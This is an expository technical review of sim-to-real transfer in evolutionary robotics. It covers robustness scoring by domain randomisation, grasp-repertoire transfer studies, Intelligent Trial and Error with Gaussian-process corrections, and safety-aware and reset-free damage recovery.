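Any screen that learns from a real robot is limited by the number of robot trials. TBR-Evolution had 60 trials for several hundred gaits. Another way to screen a repertoire is to rerun each controller in the simulator many times with different friction, mass, starting position, sensor noise or motor response, and keep those that still work. This uses domain randomisation as a test and needs no robot during the search.

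*Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* calls such a test a robustness filter and describes its use on robots made of living tissue. Researchers added noise to the control systems of the simulated designs to see which still worked. They then measured how designs performed in reality and fed the results back into the simulation as constraints. The largest tests of the idea involve robot arms with repertoires of ways to pick up an object.

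### Scoring a controller by how often it survives

The score of a controller c is the share of varied simulations in which it succeeds:

R(c) = (1/N) × Σᵢ s(c, vᵢ)

N is the number of reruns, vᵢ is the set of conditions in rerun i, and s is 1 if the controller succeeds under those conditions and 0 if it fails. Suppose a repertoire contains three controllers that each lifted a mug in the original simulation, and the experimenter reruns each one 100 times.

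| Grasp | How it works in the simulator | Successes in 100 reruns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The fingers close around the handle | 94 | 0.94 |
| B | One fingertip catches the rim at an exact spot | 11 | 0.11 |
| C | A finger sinks into the wall of the mug, which the contact model wrongly allows | 97 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the screen removes B, which needs one exact setting. B might exploit the simulator or just be a delicate grasp, but it would be of little use either way. C passes because all 100 reruns use the same wrong contact model. If MAP-Elites compared the scores of A and C to fill one cell, C would win.

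An exploit can also survive when the experimenter varies the right quantity over the wrong range. Suppose the real friction coefficient is 0.3 and a grasp needs at least 0.45. If the experimenter samples friction evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 for the reruns, the grasp never fails and gets a perfect score. Sampling from 0.2 to 0.9 instead lowers the score to about 0.64.

For a walking robot, the experimenter also has to decide what counts as success. If gaits pass by covering at least 80% of their original distance, one that gets a fifth of its speed from inaccurate simulated friction could lose all of that extra speed and still pass.

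Too few reruns can also let weak grasps pass. A grasp that survives half of all possible variations has a one-in-eight chance of surviving three in a row, so if the search tries hundreds of thousands of grasps, many weak ones will pass a test with three reruns. MAP-Elites makes this worse because it keeps the highest score in each cell, which may be due to luck. Doncieux (2025) notes in *Extract-QD Framework* that quality-diversity algorithms, the family that includes MAP-Elites, were originally designed for deterministic environments, and offers a version for noisy ones. With 100 reruns, luck rarely changes a score by more than 0.1.

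### A trial of 7,183 grasps

The main evidence comes from Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*. They used three quality-diversity algorithms in the PyBullet simulator to build repertoires of movements for reaching and grasping 32 objects from a standard set, including a strawberry, a mug and a power drill. Building each repertoire took 400,000 simulated attempts.

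They then ran 7,183 of these grasps, all successful in simulation, on three real robots. The robots replayed each movement without tracking the object, so they could not correct a grasp that started to go wrong. A grasp counted as successful if the object did not fall when the team disturbed the hand.

| Robot | Grasps tried | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter with a two-finger gripper | 6,815 | 33% |
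| UR5 with a dexterous Schunk hand | 191 | 38% |
| Franka Research 3 with a two-finger gripper | 177 | 44% |

Overall, 34% transferred, which gives the kind of unscreened baseline that TBR-Evolution lacks. The three robots are hard to compare because Baxter was tested on more of the difficult objects. The transfer rate was 44% for medium objects, 38% for small ones and 29% for large ones.

The algorithm mattered too. A variant of MAP-Elites that also optimised grasp stability reached 41%, while two algorithms that used only whether a grasp succeeded reached 31% and 33%.

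### How well the scores predicted transfer

Huber and colleagues compared four scores, each based on 100 reruns. For one, they shifted the object's starting position, typically by about 5 mm, the error they had measured in their vision system. For another, they added noise to the arm's joint positions, also at a measured level. For the friction score, they used ranges they had tuned by hand, and for the mixture score, they varied everything at once.

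All four were positively correlated with transfer on all three robots, but the average correlation was only 0.27. With an overall transfer rate of 34%, if a pass-or-fail score with that correlation passed half of the grasps, about 47% of those would transfer, compared with 21% of the rest.

Choosing only the very best grasps gave better results, as the team found with the mixture score on the Franka arm.

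| Grasps tried on the robot | Share that transferred |
|---|---|
| The five with the lowest scores | 38% |
| A random selection | 44% |
| The five with the highest scores | 60% |
| The five with the highest scores after further evolution | 84% |

The lowest-scoring grasps transferred almost as often as random ones, so the score was better at finding good grasps than at identifying bad ones. This is fine for a robot that needs one reliable way to pick up a mug, but deleting every low-scoring grasp from a repertoire would remove many that work.

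The 84% came from TR-ME (Transferability Robustified MAP-Elites). It starts with a finished repertoire and runs MAP-Elites again, using the mixture score to decide which grasp each cell keeps. A grasp that works under many conditions can therefore replace a more fragile one that performs better in the original simulation. The robot experiment used the repertoire from this second search after 20,000 evaluations. The search needed no robot trials, but it needed two million simulated grasps if each evaluation took the full 100 reruns.

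Optimising against an imperfect score can produce controllers that exploit the score. That does not seem to have happened much here, since the transfer rate went up. However, 16% of the best grasps failed on the robot even though their scores were close to 1, meaning that they survived nearly every variation. The score therefore overestimates the probability of success. Huber and colleagues do not say how many trials the 60% and 84% are based on. If there were 25 trials for each rate, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The robot also ran only the highest-scoring grasps, so the transfer rate for the rest of the improved repertoire is unknown.

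### Errors that every rerun shares

The team identified five main causes of failure. Some of them were errors that none of the reruns varied.

| Cause | Example | Did the reruns vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile grasp | A grasp works only under the exact simulated conditions | Yes |
| Friction | An object slips out of the fingers because its real surface has several textures and the simulated one has only one | Partly |
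| Contact | The gripper pushes into part of the object to lift it | No |
| Mass distribution | The gripper presses on the side of an object, which lifts it, and catches it in the air | No |
| Object shape | The gripper holds a part of a padlock that does not exist on the real one | No |

The contact, mass and shape failures are simulator exploits in the sense used here, because the grasps succeed only where the simulator is wrong. Varying the object's position might catch a few of them by accident, if a finger can sink into the object only at one spot. But if the simulated padlock has an extra part, varying its position doesn't correct the error, because the part is present in all 100 reruns.

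The team varied rolling and spinning friction, which resist an object's rotation against the finger, but they do not mention varying sliding friction. The ranges ran from the simulator's default values to four times those values, so a grasp that relied on a default being too high would never have been tested at a lower value.

The scores separated good grasps from bad ones more reliably on the dexterous hand than on the two-finger grippers. Huber and colleagues suggest that the contact model lets grasps that squeeze an object from opposite sides succeed too easily. If so, such a grasp would score highly whatever its real quality, and more reruns would not help.

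The team did not report how often each cause occurred, so we can't tell what share of the failures were exploits. Other causes had nothing to do with the physics engine. For example, a cable on the Schunk hand prevented some movements, and repeated handling changed the shape of the softer objects.

Combining the score with a robot trial can help identify why a grasp failed, which a disparity measurement alone cannot do. If a grasp with a score of 0.1 fails on the robot, it was probably fragile. If one with a score of 0.99 fails, the likely cause is a simulation error in something the reruns did not vary, provided the robot and set-up are working properly. High-scoring grasps that fail are therefore the place to start when looking for flaws in a simulator. Huber's team proposes varying the mass distribution as well, but says that doing this realistically is an open problem.

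### Follow-up work on grasp repertoires

In a later experiment, reported in *Speeding up 6-DoF Grasp Sampling with Quality-Diversity*, Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2024) evolved only the position and orientation of the hand and left the arm's movement to a planner. They again reran each grasp 100 times, shaking the simulated hand twice per rerun, once by moving it and once by rotating it. The score was the fraction of the 200 shakes that the grasp survived, so a grasp that always survives the movement but always drops the object during the rotation scores 0.5, although it never survives both shakes in a rerun.

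The team tried the highest-scoring grasps for a bowl, a mug, a bleach bottle and a power drill. With a two-finger Panda gripper, 95% transferred, compared with 72% for a four-finger Allegro hand. Every attempt on the bowl, mug and bottle succeeded. The failures were mostly grasps that used only two of the Allegro's fingers and did not apply enough force to lift the drill. The team attributes them to a difference between simulated and real forces, another error that the reruns did not vary.

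The 95% is impressive, but four objects are far fewer than 32, and it is unclear how much of the result is due to the score. The team did not test random or low-scoring grasps for comparison, and the new system also located objects with a camera and discarded grasps that would have hit the table.

*QDGset* (Huber, Hélénon and colleagues, 2024) has since applied the method on a much larger scale, providing 62 million simulated grasps on about 40,000 objects, with an estimated probability that each grasp will transfer to the real world. Huber and colleagues ran none of these grasps on a robot for that article and left real-world use to future work. Because grasps with near-perfect scores failed 16% of the time on the Franka arm, it seems safer to use such labels to rank grasps than to read them as probabilities.

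### Why variation helped with grasping but not in the T-maze

In the T-maze experiment, the controllers that coped best with varied simulations did no better on the real e-puck than those evolved without variation. The grasping results seem to contradict this, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

One difference is that the grasping study could compare thousands of individual controllers, while the T-maze experiment had only ten runs of each method. It takes roughly 100 trials to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27, so the same weak relationship could have existed in the T-maze undetected.

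The task probably matters too. A grasp is short, and its success depends heavily on where the object is relative to the fingers. In a real trial, the object is usually a few millimetres out of place, so the trial resembles one of the varied reruns. The e-puck's network reacts to its sensors throughout the run. If the robot turns slightly too far, its next readings and movement also change, so an error that no simulation included has many chances to affect the result.

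This also means that the grasping scores partly predict tolerance of a misplaced object, which is useful but has little to do with exploits.

A better noise model could be another reason, because Huber's team measured two of their noise levels on real equipment, while the noise-based method in the T-maze was an incomplete re-implementation. The evidence is mixed, because the joint-noise score used a measured level but had the lowest correlation of the four, 0.24, so the hand-tuned friction score did at least as well. All four scores may simply have measured grasp firmness. Repeating the analysis with deliberately unrealistic noise levels would show how much measuring the noise contributed.

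### Current practice in moving controllers to robots

Most current work on the reality gap trains a single neural-network controller instead of screening a repertoire. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) survey this work and distinguish between making the simulator more accurate and making the controller cope with the simulator's errors. They recommend doing both, then testing on the robot, adjusting the simulator and training again.

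System identification is a common way to improve the simulator. The experimenter records the real robot and adjusts quantities such as mass, friction and delay until the simulation matches. However, different settings can fit the same recording. A block may be hard to push because it is heavy, the table is rough, or both. If the fitted simulation has too much friction and too little mass, a controller that lifts the simulated block would fail on the real one.

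Adjusting parameters is not enough when the simulator's equations are wrong, as when they treat a flexible part as rigid. Researchers can then train a residual model, often a neural network, to predict the difference between the simulator and the real robot, and add that prediction to the simulator's output. Aljalbout and colleagues describe examples for fast-flying quadrotors and a soft pneumatic arm. Other models correct the commands sent to the motors. Such models could in principle remove an exploit that every varied simulation shares, but only if the robot data cover the relevant behaviour. Recordings of ordinary grasps, for example, would provide little information about what happens when a finger presses into the side of a mug.

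Domain randomisation is one of the most widely used ways to make a controller cope with the remaining errors. Some methods use real data to choose how widely to vary each condition. Randomised training has contributed to robot hands that handle objects skilfully, four-legged robots that walk, and drones that race at champion level. The controllers in these robots react to their sensors, unlike the grasps that Huber's team replayed from start to finish.

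Aljalbout and colleagues warn that controllers can still do well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies. Contact remains a major source of error. Most simulators also assume that motors respond instantly, and few model how a battery's voltage drops under load. Manufacturers often hide the filters and safety limits in a robot's own software, so an experimenter may not know what to vary.

The survey recommends measuring how well results in simulation correlate with results in reality. This correlation can't be calculated from the original simulated results for the 7,183 grasps, because every grasp succeeded. Rerunning them under varied conditions at least produced differences to compare.

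Recent quality-diversity studies do not always reach that stage. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) used a language model to write the success test, fitness function and behaviour descriptors for four tasks, such as opening a drawer, and evaluated the resulting repertoires in simulation. The search could also exploit an error in the success test, and varying the physics would not reveal that error.

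Kappel, Khoramshahi and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites in *QDTraj* to evolve trajectories for moving hinged and sliding parts, with an average of 704 trajectories per task across 30 simulated joints. They showed two of these trajectories running on a real Franka arm, which is too few to estimate what share of a repertoire would transfer.

Their simulation also reverses the real task. The real arm has to pull a door open, for example, but in simulation the gripper takes hold of the door and the simulator drives the hinge while the arm follows loosely. The score is the share of the hinge's movement completed before the gripper loses contact. A grip that holds in simulation might slip if the real hinge is stiff, and varying the object's position would not test for that.

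In *QDTraj*, Kappel and colleagues use compliant control, which lets the arm give way slightly when it meets unexpected forces, to absorb modest errors in the model. When an error is too large for the arm to absorb, they choose a different trajectory from the repertoire. In a separate short paper, *Towards Robust Prehensile Manipulation in Open-Ended Environments*, Kappel, Khoramshahi and colleagues (2026) say only that compliant control has the potential to reduce the gap between simulation and reality.

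## Correcting a repertoire's predictions by trials on the robot

A trial on the robot can expose errors that rerunning a controller under varied physics misses because every rerun shares them. Cully and colleagues built their repertoire of about 13,000 hexapod gaits for Intelligent Trial and Error, a method that relies on such trials instead of trying to remove exploits in advance. When the robot needs a gait, it tries the one with the highest simulated speed and measures how fast it really walks. If the gait is much slower than predicted, the algorithm lowers its predictions for that gait and similar ones, and the robot tries another.

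The simulated search ends before the first robot trial, so the trials can only change the predicted speeds of gaits already in the repertoire. In the transferability approach, by contrast, robot trials influence which controllers evolve.

### Updating the predictions and choosing the next gait

A few trials have to correct the predictions for thousands of gaits. Cully's team used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty. The model assumes that similar gaits have similar errors, so a bad result for one gait lowers the predictions for others like it. The similarity of two gaits is a correlation between 0 and 1, calculated from the distance between their behaviour descriptors.

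Without other information, a Gaussian process usually starts with the same prediction everywhere. The team started it from the simulated speeds instead, which makes the repertoire a prior, meaning a set of predictions held before any robot data arrive. The model then only has to learn how far the simulator is wrong. After t trials, the predicted speed of gait x is

μₜ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

P(x) is the simulated speed of gait x. The list m contains the speeds measured in the trials, and p contains the simulated speeds of the same gaits, so m − p lists the simulator's errors. The list k contains the correlations between x and each tested gait. K is a table of the correlations among the tested gaits, with a small number (0.001 for the hexapod) added along its diagonal to allow for measurement noise. Multiplying by the inverse of K keeps two trials of almost the same gait from counting as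 two independent results.

The uncertainty σ comes from the same quantities:

σₜ²(x) = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k

It starts at 1 for every gait and falls almost to zero for a gait that the robot has tried. The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of

μₜ(x) + κσₜ(x)

where κ sets how much the search favours unfamiliar gaits. The team used a low value of 0.05 for the hexapod, because the simulated search had already explored widely.

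Suppose gait A has the highest simulated speed in the repertoire, 0.40 m/s. All the uncertainties are equal at the start, so the robot tries A first. It walks at only 0.10 m/s, an error of −0.30. After one trial, if we ignore the tiny noise term, the first formula reduces to the simulated speed plus the correlation with A times this error. Gait B is similar to A (correlation 0.8), so its predicted speed drops to 0.38 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.14 m/s. Gait C is very different (correlation 0.05), so its predicted speed only drops to 0.30 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.285 m/s.

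| Gait | Simulated speed | Correlation with A | New prediction | Uncertainty | Prediction + 0.05 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.285 | 1.00 | 0.335 |

The robot tries C next, even though B was much faster in simulation. If A and B exploit the same simulator error, one trial has screened out both.

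The search stops when the best speed measured so far is at least 90% of the highest current prediction for any gait. After the first trial, the best measured speed is 0.10 m/s and the highest prediction is 0.285 m/s, so the search continues. If C then walks at 0.27 m/s, no prediction in this small repertoire is higher, so the search stops and the robot keeps C.

The inverse distance weighting used on the four-legged robot moved the estimate for a gait unlike any tested one towards the average of the measured disparities. In this model, the correction for unfamiliar behaviour fades to zero, leaving the simulated speed as the prediction. A new kind of exploit therefore keeps its high prediction until the robot tries it or finds something nearly as fast.

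The model also handles unexpectedly fast gaits better. In the transferability approach, a gait that is faster than predicted gets a high disparity, just like one that is slower. A Gaussian process instead raises its predictions for that gait and its neighbours. The robot still has to try one of them first, which is unlikely if their simulated speeds are low.

### What counts as a similar gait

For the hexapod, similarity depends on the proportion of time each foot spends on the ground. With the team's settings, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a descriptor distance of about 0.22. Two gaits are this far apart if one foot spends 22 percentage points more time on the ground in one gait than in the other, and the other five feet spend equal time on the ground in both. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a distance of about 1.06, slightly more than if one foot were always down in one gait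 and always up in the other.

The team could adjust how quickly the correlation falls with distance. At the value they chose, a single trial changes the predictions for about 10% of the repertoire, or some 1,300 gaits, by more than a quarter of the correction made to the tested gait. Doubling the value raises the share to 80%, while halving it leaves even neighbouring gaits largely unaffected. In simulated tests, spreading corrections widely shortened the search but slightly reduced the speed of the final gait. When corrections spread very narrowly, the search rarely finished within 20 trials.

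Foot contacts are only a rough guide to which gaits share an exploit. Suppose B does not exploit the simulator and would walk at 0.38 m/s on the robot. Its prediction still falls to 0.14 m/s because its foot contacts are nearly the same as A's, and the robot ends up using C, at 0.27 m/s, without trying B. Conversely, a gait that depends on the same friction error as A but uses different feet would keep its high prediction, and the robot would use another trial to test it.

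*Bayesian Optimization Using Domain Knowledge on the ATRIAS Biped* (2017) describes one way to reduce the first kind of mistake. It uses a separate Gaussian process to estimate the mismatch between simulation and hardware, and includes that estimate when calculating how similar two controllers are. When a controller fails, predictions drop mainly for controllers with both a similar simulated score and a similar estimated mismatch. Controllers with an equally good simulated score but a low estimated mismatch remain candidates because they count as distant from the failed one.

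### Results on the hexapod

Cully's team tested the physical hexapod in six conditions. In each condition, they ran the search five times with each of eight independently evolved repertoires, for a total of 40 runs per condition and 240 overall. The table gives speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Median after the search | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26–0.36 |
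| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18–0.26 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17–0.26 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21–0.33 |

In the four damaged conditions, the search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. T-Resilience had used 25 trials and about 19 minutes, though it did not need two weeks of computing beforehand. Only two of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials, and in those the team kept the fastest gait it had tested.

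The undamaged robot is again the most informative case for simulator errors. The search took a median of three trials on it, with a 5th percentile of two. A run can stop after one trial only if the first gait tried, which is the fastest in simulation, reaches 90% of the highest remaining prediction, so that gait must have fallen short in nearly every run.

Cully and colleagues do not report the speed of the first gait, so how far it fell short is unclear. The fastest gaits in comparable repertoires reached about 0.40 m/s in simulation, while the gaits that the searches ended on had a median of 0.32 m/s on the undamaged robot. Camera error explains little of this difference, since the camera's median reading was only 2.2% below the distance measured by hand. But the 90% test does not distinguish a first gait that walked at 0.33 m/s from one that fell over, since both would have failed. Three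 trials are therefore compatible with a few outright exploits at the top of the repertoire, or with a simulator that slightly overestimates the speed of fast gaits.

When the robot flipped over, the camera software reported distances of several metres forwards or backwards, so the team counted any reading below zero or above two metres as zero. This uses falls as evidence, whereas T-Resilience ignored them, and it limits how much a gait can gain from false camera readings. But the trials lasted five seconds, so the two-metre limit corresponds to 0.40 m/s, and a gait that really walked faster than the best simulated one would have scored zero.

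The choice of descriptor did not seem to matter much. The team repeated the search on the undamaged robot and on the robot with an unpowered leg, this time describing gaits by how the body tilted and turned. The results were similar over 80 runs.

### What the simulated speeds contribute

A repertoire could help simply because it contains many good gaits, whatever order the robot tries them in. To find out how much the predictions add, Cully's team ran versions of the method with parts removed. They used a simulated hexapod missing one leg, because these tests would have taken months on the real robot and worn it out. The table shows the median speed of the best gait found, in metres per second.

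| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice from the repertoire | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian process on the repertoire, without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient on the repertoire | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process on the 36 controller parameters | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient on the 36 controller parameters | 0.02 | 0.06 |

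Most of the benefit comes from having a repertoire. Trying 17 of its gaits at random and keeping the best gives 0.21 m/s, while searching the controller parameters directly finds no working controller. Using the simulated speeds to choose the trials raises the result to 0.26 m/s.

This comparison probably makes the simulated speeds look more useful than they would be on a real robot. The damaged robot ran in the same physics engine that had produced the repertoire, apart from the missing leg and some random error in the measured distances, so a gait that exploited the engine would have worked just as well in the test. Such gaits would be among the fastest in simulation but would do worse on a physical robot, where choosing by simulated speed might therefore have less of an advantage over choosing at random. The team did not run the random version on the physical hexapod.

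### A robot arm with broken joints

The same method worked on an arm with eight joints that moves in a plane and has to drop a ball into a bin. Each repertoire held more than 11,000 arm positions, described by where the gripper ends up. For each gripper location, MAP-Elites kept the position whose joint angles varied least. In the robot trials, the score was the distance between the gripper and the bin.

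Cully's team tested 14 kinds of damage, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees or one with a permanent 45-degree error, with 15 repertoires each. In 12 of the 14 cases, every run brought the gripper within 5 cm of the bin's centre, and the median number of trials was below 11. In the other two cases, 60% and 80% of runs succeeded.

The arm experiment provides little evidence about exploits, because the arm touches nothing while it moves and the simulator has no foot contact or ground friction to model incorrectly. Nearly all of the mismatch must have come from the damage. In the two difficult cases, according to Cully and colleagues, the positions that would have worked were not in the repertoire. No number of trials can find a controller that MAP-Elites did not keep, so a walking robot would have the same problem if an exploit had displaced the only useful gait in its cell.

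### Tests on two other walking robots

The clearest evidence of exploits, or something very like them, comes from a later test on the Minitaur, a commercial four-legged robot. In *Learning and adapting quadruped gaits with the “Intelligent Trial & Error” algorithm*, Dalin, Desreumaux and Mouret (2019) evolved ten repertoires of about 16,000 gaits each, describing each gait by how much torque every leg used in each quarter of a step cycle. They made the reality gap larger by leaving out an improved motor model that another team had developed for this robot.

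On the undamaged robot, the gaits that performed best in simulation covered a median of 0.18 metres in ten seconds. After ten trials, the best gait found covered 0.9 metres. The repertoires already contained gaits that went five times as far as those ranked highest in simulation.

Dalin and colleagues also locked one front leg in a retracted position, on the robot and in the simulator. The simulated robot reached a median of 1 metre after five trials, while the real one needed 20 trials to reach 0.9 metres. The repertoires and the damage were the same, so most of the extra trials were presumably needed to correct the simulator's errors.

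To protect the motors, the team cut the power whenever the current stayed above 25 amps for a second, which Dalin and colleagues say prevented many fast, dynamic gaits. This makes the low first result harder to interpret, because some of the top-ranked gaits may have failed when the robot switched off, even if the simulated physics was right. The team also did not compare the Gaussian process with random choice. The best of any ten gaits will usually beat the first, so part of the rise from 0.18 to 0.9 metres would have happened without a Gaussian process.

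In a second replication, with a different hexapod, Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021, *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*) set the simulated friction coefficient to a fairly high 0.7 to discourage gaits that drag their feet. The real robot's feet slipped on the laboratory's carpet. Mailer's team suggests that the evolved gaits relied on the simulated grip. They did not measure the carpet's friction, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, these gaits exploited the simulator even though they look like ordinary walking.

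The undamaged robot needed 9 to 12 trials, compared with 2 to 5 for Cully's hexapod. Mailer and colleagues put this down to a slightly larger reality gap. The Gaussian process may also have contributed, because after each trial it corrects its predictions only for similar gaits. Suppose low friction makes every gait 30% slower than predicted. The robot tries a gait with a predicted speed of 0.40 m/s and walks at 0.28 m/s. A very different gait is still predicted to reach 0.38 m/s, so the robot has to try that too. The search can't stop until every prediction above about 0.31 m/s has come down. A model that also estimated a single correction for the whole repertoire could learn this sort of error in a couple of trials.

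Mailer's team ran only six searches on the robot, two without damage and four with one or two legs locked. All four damaged cases ended with a gait about twice as fast as the standard one, though slower than in simulation. The team also ran 840 simulated searches to compare repertoires of 20,000 and 40,000 cells, with about 90% of the cells filled. The smaller repertoires led to faster gaits after most kinds of damage, but when two adjacent legs failed, the larger ones reached a similar speed in fewer trials. For the same number of simulated gaits, more gaits compete for each cell in a smaller repertoire. This would also favour exploits, but the team could not tell from simulated searches whether it did.

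### The cost of trying an exploit

Intelligent Trial and Error detects an exploit only by running it on the robot. Exploits tend to have the highest simulated speeds, so they are among the first gaits the robot tries. One trial can lower the predicted speeds of a whole group of exploits with similar foot contacts, but each unrelated group needs its own trial. If a repertoire held eight unrelated groups, each faster in simulation than any gait that works, the robot would have to try at least eight exploits before it reached a working gait. At eight seconds per trial, this would take Cully's hexapod about a minute.

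Falls during trials matter more than the time the trials take. A hexapod can usually survive a bad gait, but a heavy two-legged robot may not. Rai, Antonova and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* that hexapods and four-legged robots spend much of each step in a stable position, whereas bipeds are off balance for much of theirs. A few failed trials on a biped could therefore end the experiment.

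The search also leaves most of the repertoire unchecked. Three trials on the undamaged hexapod noticeably change the predictions for at most about 30% of the gaits, and the rest keep their simulated speeds even if those are wrong. This is fine when the robot only has to walk forwards quickly, because the search stops once it finds a good gait. It is not enough to identify which of the 13,000 gaits are exploits, since the trials test only three of them and give a rough indication for some others.

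A controller that exploits the simulator can pass even when it is tested on the robot. If its gait covers the predicted distance by a different movement, the prediction still counts as correct, as with the distance measure in T-Resilience. Here, the predictions for similar gaits then also rely too heavily on the simulator.

A lowered prediction, like a high disparity, could be due to either a simulator error or damage to the robot. Only corrections for simulator errors should still apply after the robot is repaired. An experimenter could partly separate the two causes by first running a search on the intact robot and saving the corrections. Any further drop after an accident would then more likely be due to the damage.

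### Avoiding dangerous trials

*Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) changed the method so that the robot avoids trials likely to harm it. The team had in mind the iCub, a humanoid robot that costs around 250,000 euros. Their repertoires contained about 1,500 ways for it to crawl. For each one, the simulator recorded the robot's speed and the total force where its body touched the ground, and the team set a limit above which they considered the force unsafe.

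A second Gaussian process then predicts the force for each gait, starting from the simulated values and learning from every trial just as the first does for speed. The robot chooses the gait with the highest value of

expected improvement × probability that the gait is safe

Expected improvement is the average amount by which the model predicts that a gait will beat the best one so far. Suppose one gait has an expected improvement of 0.10 m/s but only a 20% chance of being safe, while another has 0.05 m/s and a 90% chance. Multiplying each expected improvement by the chance of safety gives 0.02 and 0.045 m/s, so the robot tries the second gait.

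The team compared three methods on a simulated iCub with four kinds of damage, such as a locked shoulder or hip. Each run had 30 trials.

| Method | Median number of unsafe trials out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Original method | About 29 |
| Speed and force as two separate objectives | More than 22 |
| Safety-aware method | Fewer than 10 for three kinds of damage, 14 for the fourth |

The safety-aware method also found the fastest safe crawling gaits in all four cases, although the difference was not statistically significant for the kind of damage with 14 unsafe trials. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) presents the method as an example of learning that actively avoids harming the robot.

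The improvement is large, but a third of the trials could still be unsafe, which is a lot for a fragile machine. The test also avoided the hardest part of the problem, because the damaged iCub was itself simulated, with physics that matched the simulator used to predict the forces. On a real robot, the force predictions would be only as good as the simulator's contact model. If a limb sinks softly into the simulated floor, the recorded force may be far too low, and the method would rate an exploit as both fast and safe. Papaspyros and colleagues acknowledge that real robots are unlikely to reproduce the stored behaviours exactly, and they had not yet tried the method on a physical iCub.

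Mailer's team kept some dangerous gaits out of the repertoire by giving a speed of zero to any simulated gait in which the legs collided or the body hit the ground. This requires no robot trials, but it works only if the simulator detects the danger, and it would also have removed unusual gaits such as walking on the elbows.

### Relying less on the repertoire

Rai's team questioned whether the robot should choose only from stored gaits. This restriction makes the search faster and safer, but the robot can never try the best controller if simulation has not selected it. In the team's own method, the robot can try any controller setting, and the simulator only helps decide which controllers are similar. One version compares simulated walks by how high the foot lifts, whether the body keeps its height and angle, and how fast the robot moves. If the simulator is badly wrong, the search can move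 to other parts of the controller space.

To test this, Rai and colleagues made a series of increasingly crude simulators and measured how well each method performed as the mismatch grew. They report that their method was more reliable than the alternatives, including the one by Cully and colleagues, especially when the mismatch was high. This fits how the two methods use simulation. An exploit's false speed goes straight into a prior built from simulated speeds, whereas a measure of similarity can still be useful when the speeds are wrong.

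The benchmark in *Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) tested recovery from damage without a repertoire. It simulated soft robots built from small blocks and disabled a fifth of each robot's actuators. The search started from the gait the robot used before the damage, tried three variations of it, then used a Gaussian process to choose six more trials. On the worse of two damage cases for each robot, this improved the scores of 69 of 75 new bodies. Among the 62 whose score had dropped after the damage, it recovered about 66% of the total loss.

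Zhang argues that repertoires are powerful but need extensive computing for each type of robot. When damage is moderate, a gait that already works may be an adequate substitute for a repertoire. Starting the search from that gait also avoids relying on a ranking of thousands of simulated gaits, where exploits do the most harm. But Zhang ran all the trials in a simulator, so some of the recovered gaits could be exploits. When Zhang accepted only final gaits that stretched the robot's body no more than the original gait did after the damage, just 48.7% of the average improvement remained. Zhang did not apply this check to the trials that led to those gaits.

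## Learning during the task, without resetting the robot

Intelligent Trial and Error searches for one fast gait, and someone has to return the robot to its starting point after every trial. A damaged robot in a collapsed building has nobody to do this. It needs to turn as well as walk forwards, and a bad trial beside a wall could damage it further. In reset-free learning, the robot starts each trial where the last one ended, so each trial can also bring it closer to its destination.

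Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, combined a simulated repertoire with a route planner so that a robot could learn during its task without being reset. Their algorithm, RTE, learns what misleading controllers actually do on the real robot and plans accordingly, rather than trying to remove them.

### Planning with corrected displacements

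Before the robot starts its task, MAP-Elites fills a repertoire using a fairly crude simulation of the intact robot. Each stored controller, called an action, runs for a fixed time (three seconds on the hexapod), and the simulator records where the robot ends up. As in Cully and Mouret's repertoire, each action leads to a different point on the floor, and the quality score favours actions that leave the robot facing along an arc. The team made two hexapod repertoires of about 1,500 actions each, using 100,000 simulated trials per repertoire.

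Intelligent Trial and Error used a Gaussian process to correct only the speed of each gait. RTE corrects how far the robot moves forwards and sideways, and how much it turns. Cully and Mouret's method measured errors in position on the robot but not errors in heading, and RTE corrects both.

The planner is a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions in the corrected model. It draws each action's outcome at random from the range that the Gaussian processes predict, so an action with an uncertain outcome ends in a different place each time. The search averages the results, makes more attempts at sequences that have done well, and returns the best first action. The robot performs only that action, measures where it ended up, updates the model, and plans again.

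Reaching the target scores 100 points, falling by 10% with each action after the first, and a collision scores −1,000. Suppose one route reaches the target in three actions but has a 5% chance of a collision on the first. Its expected score is 0.95 × 81 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about 27. A safe route that takes five actions scores about 66, so the planner chooses it.

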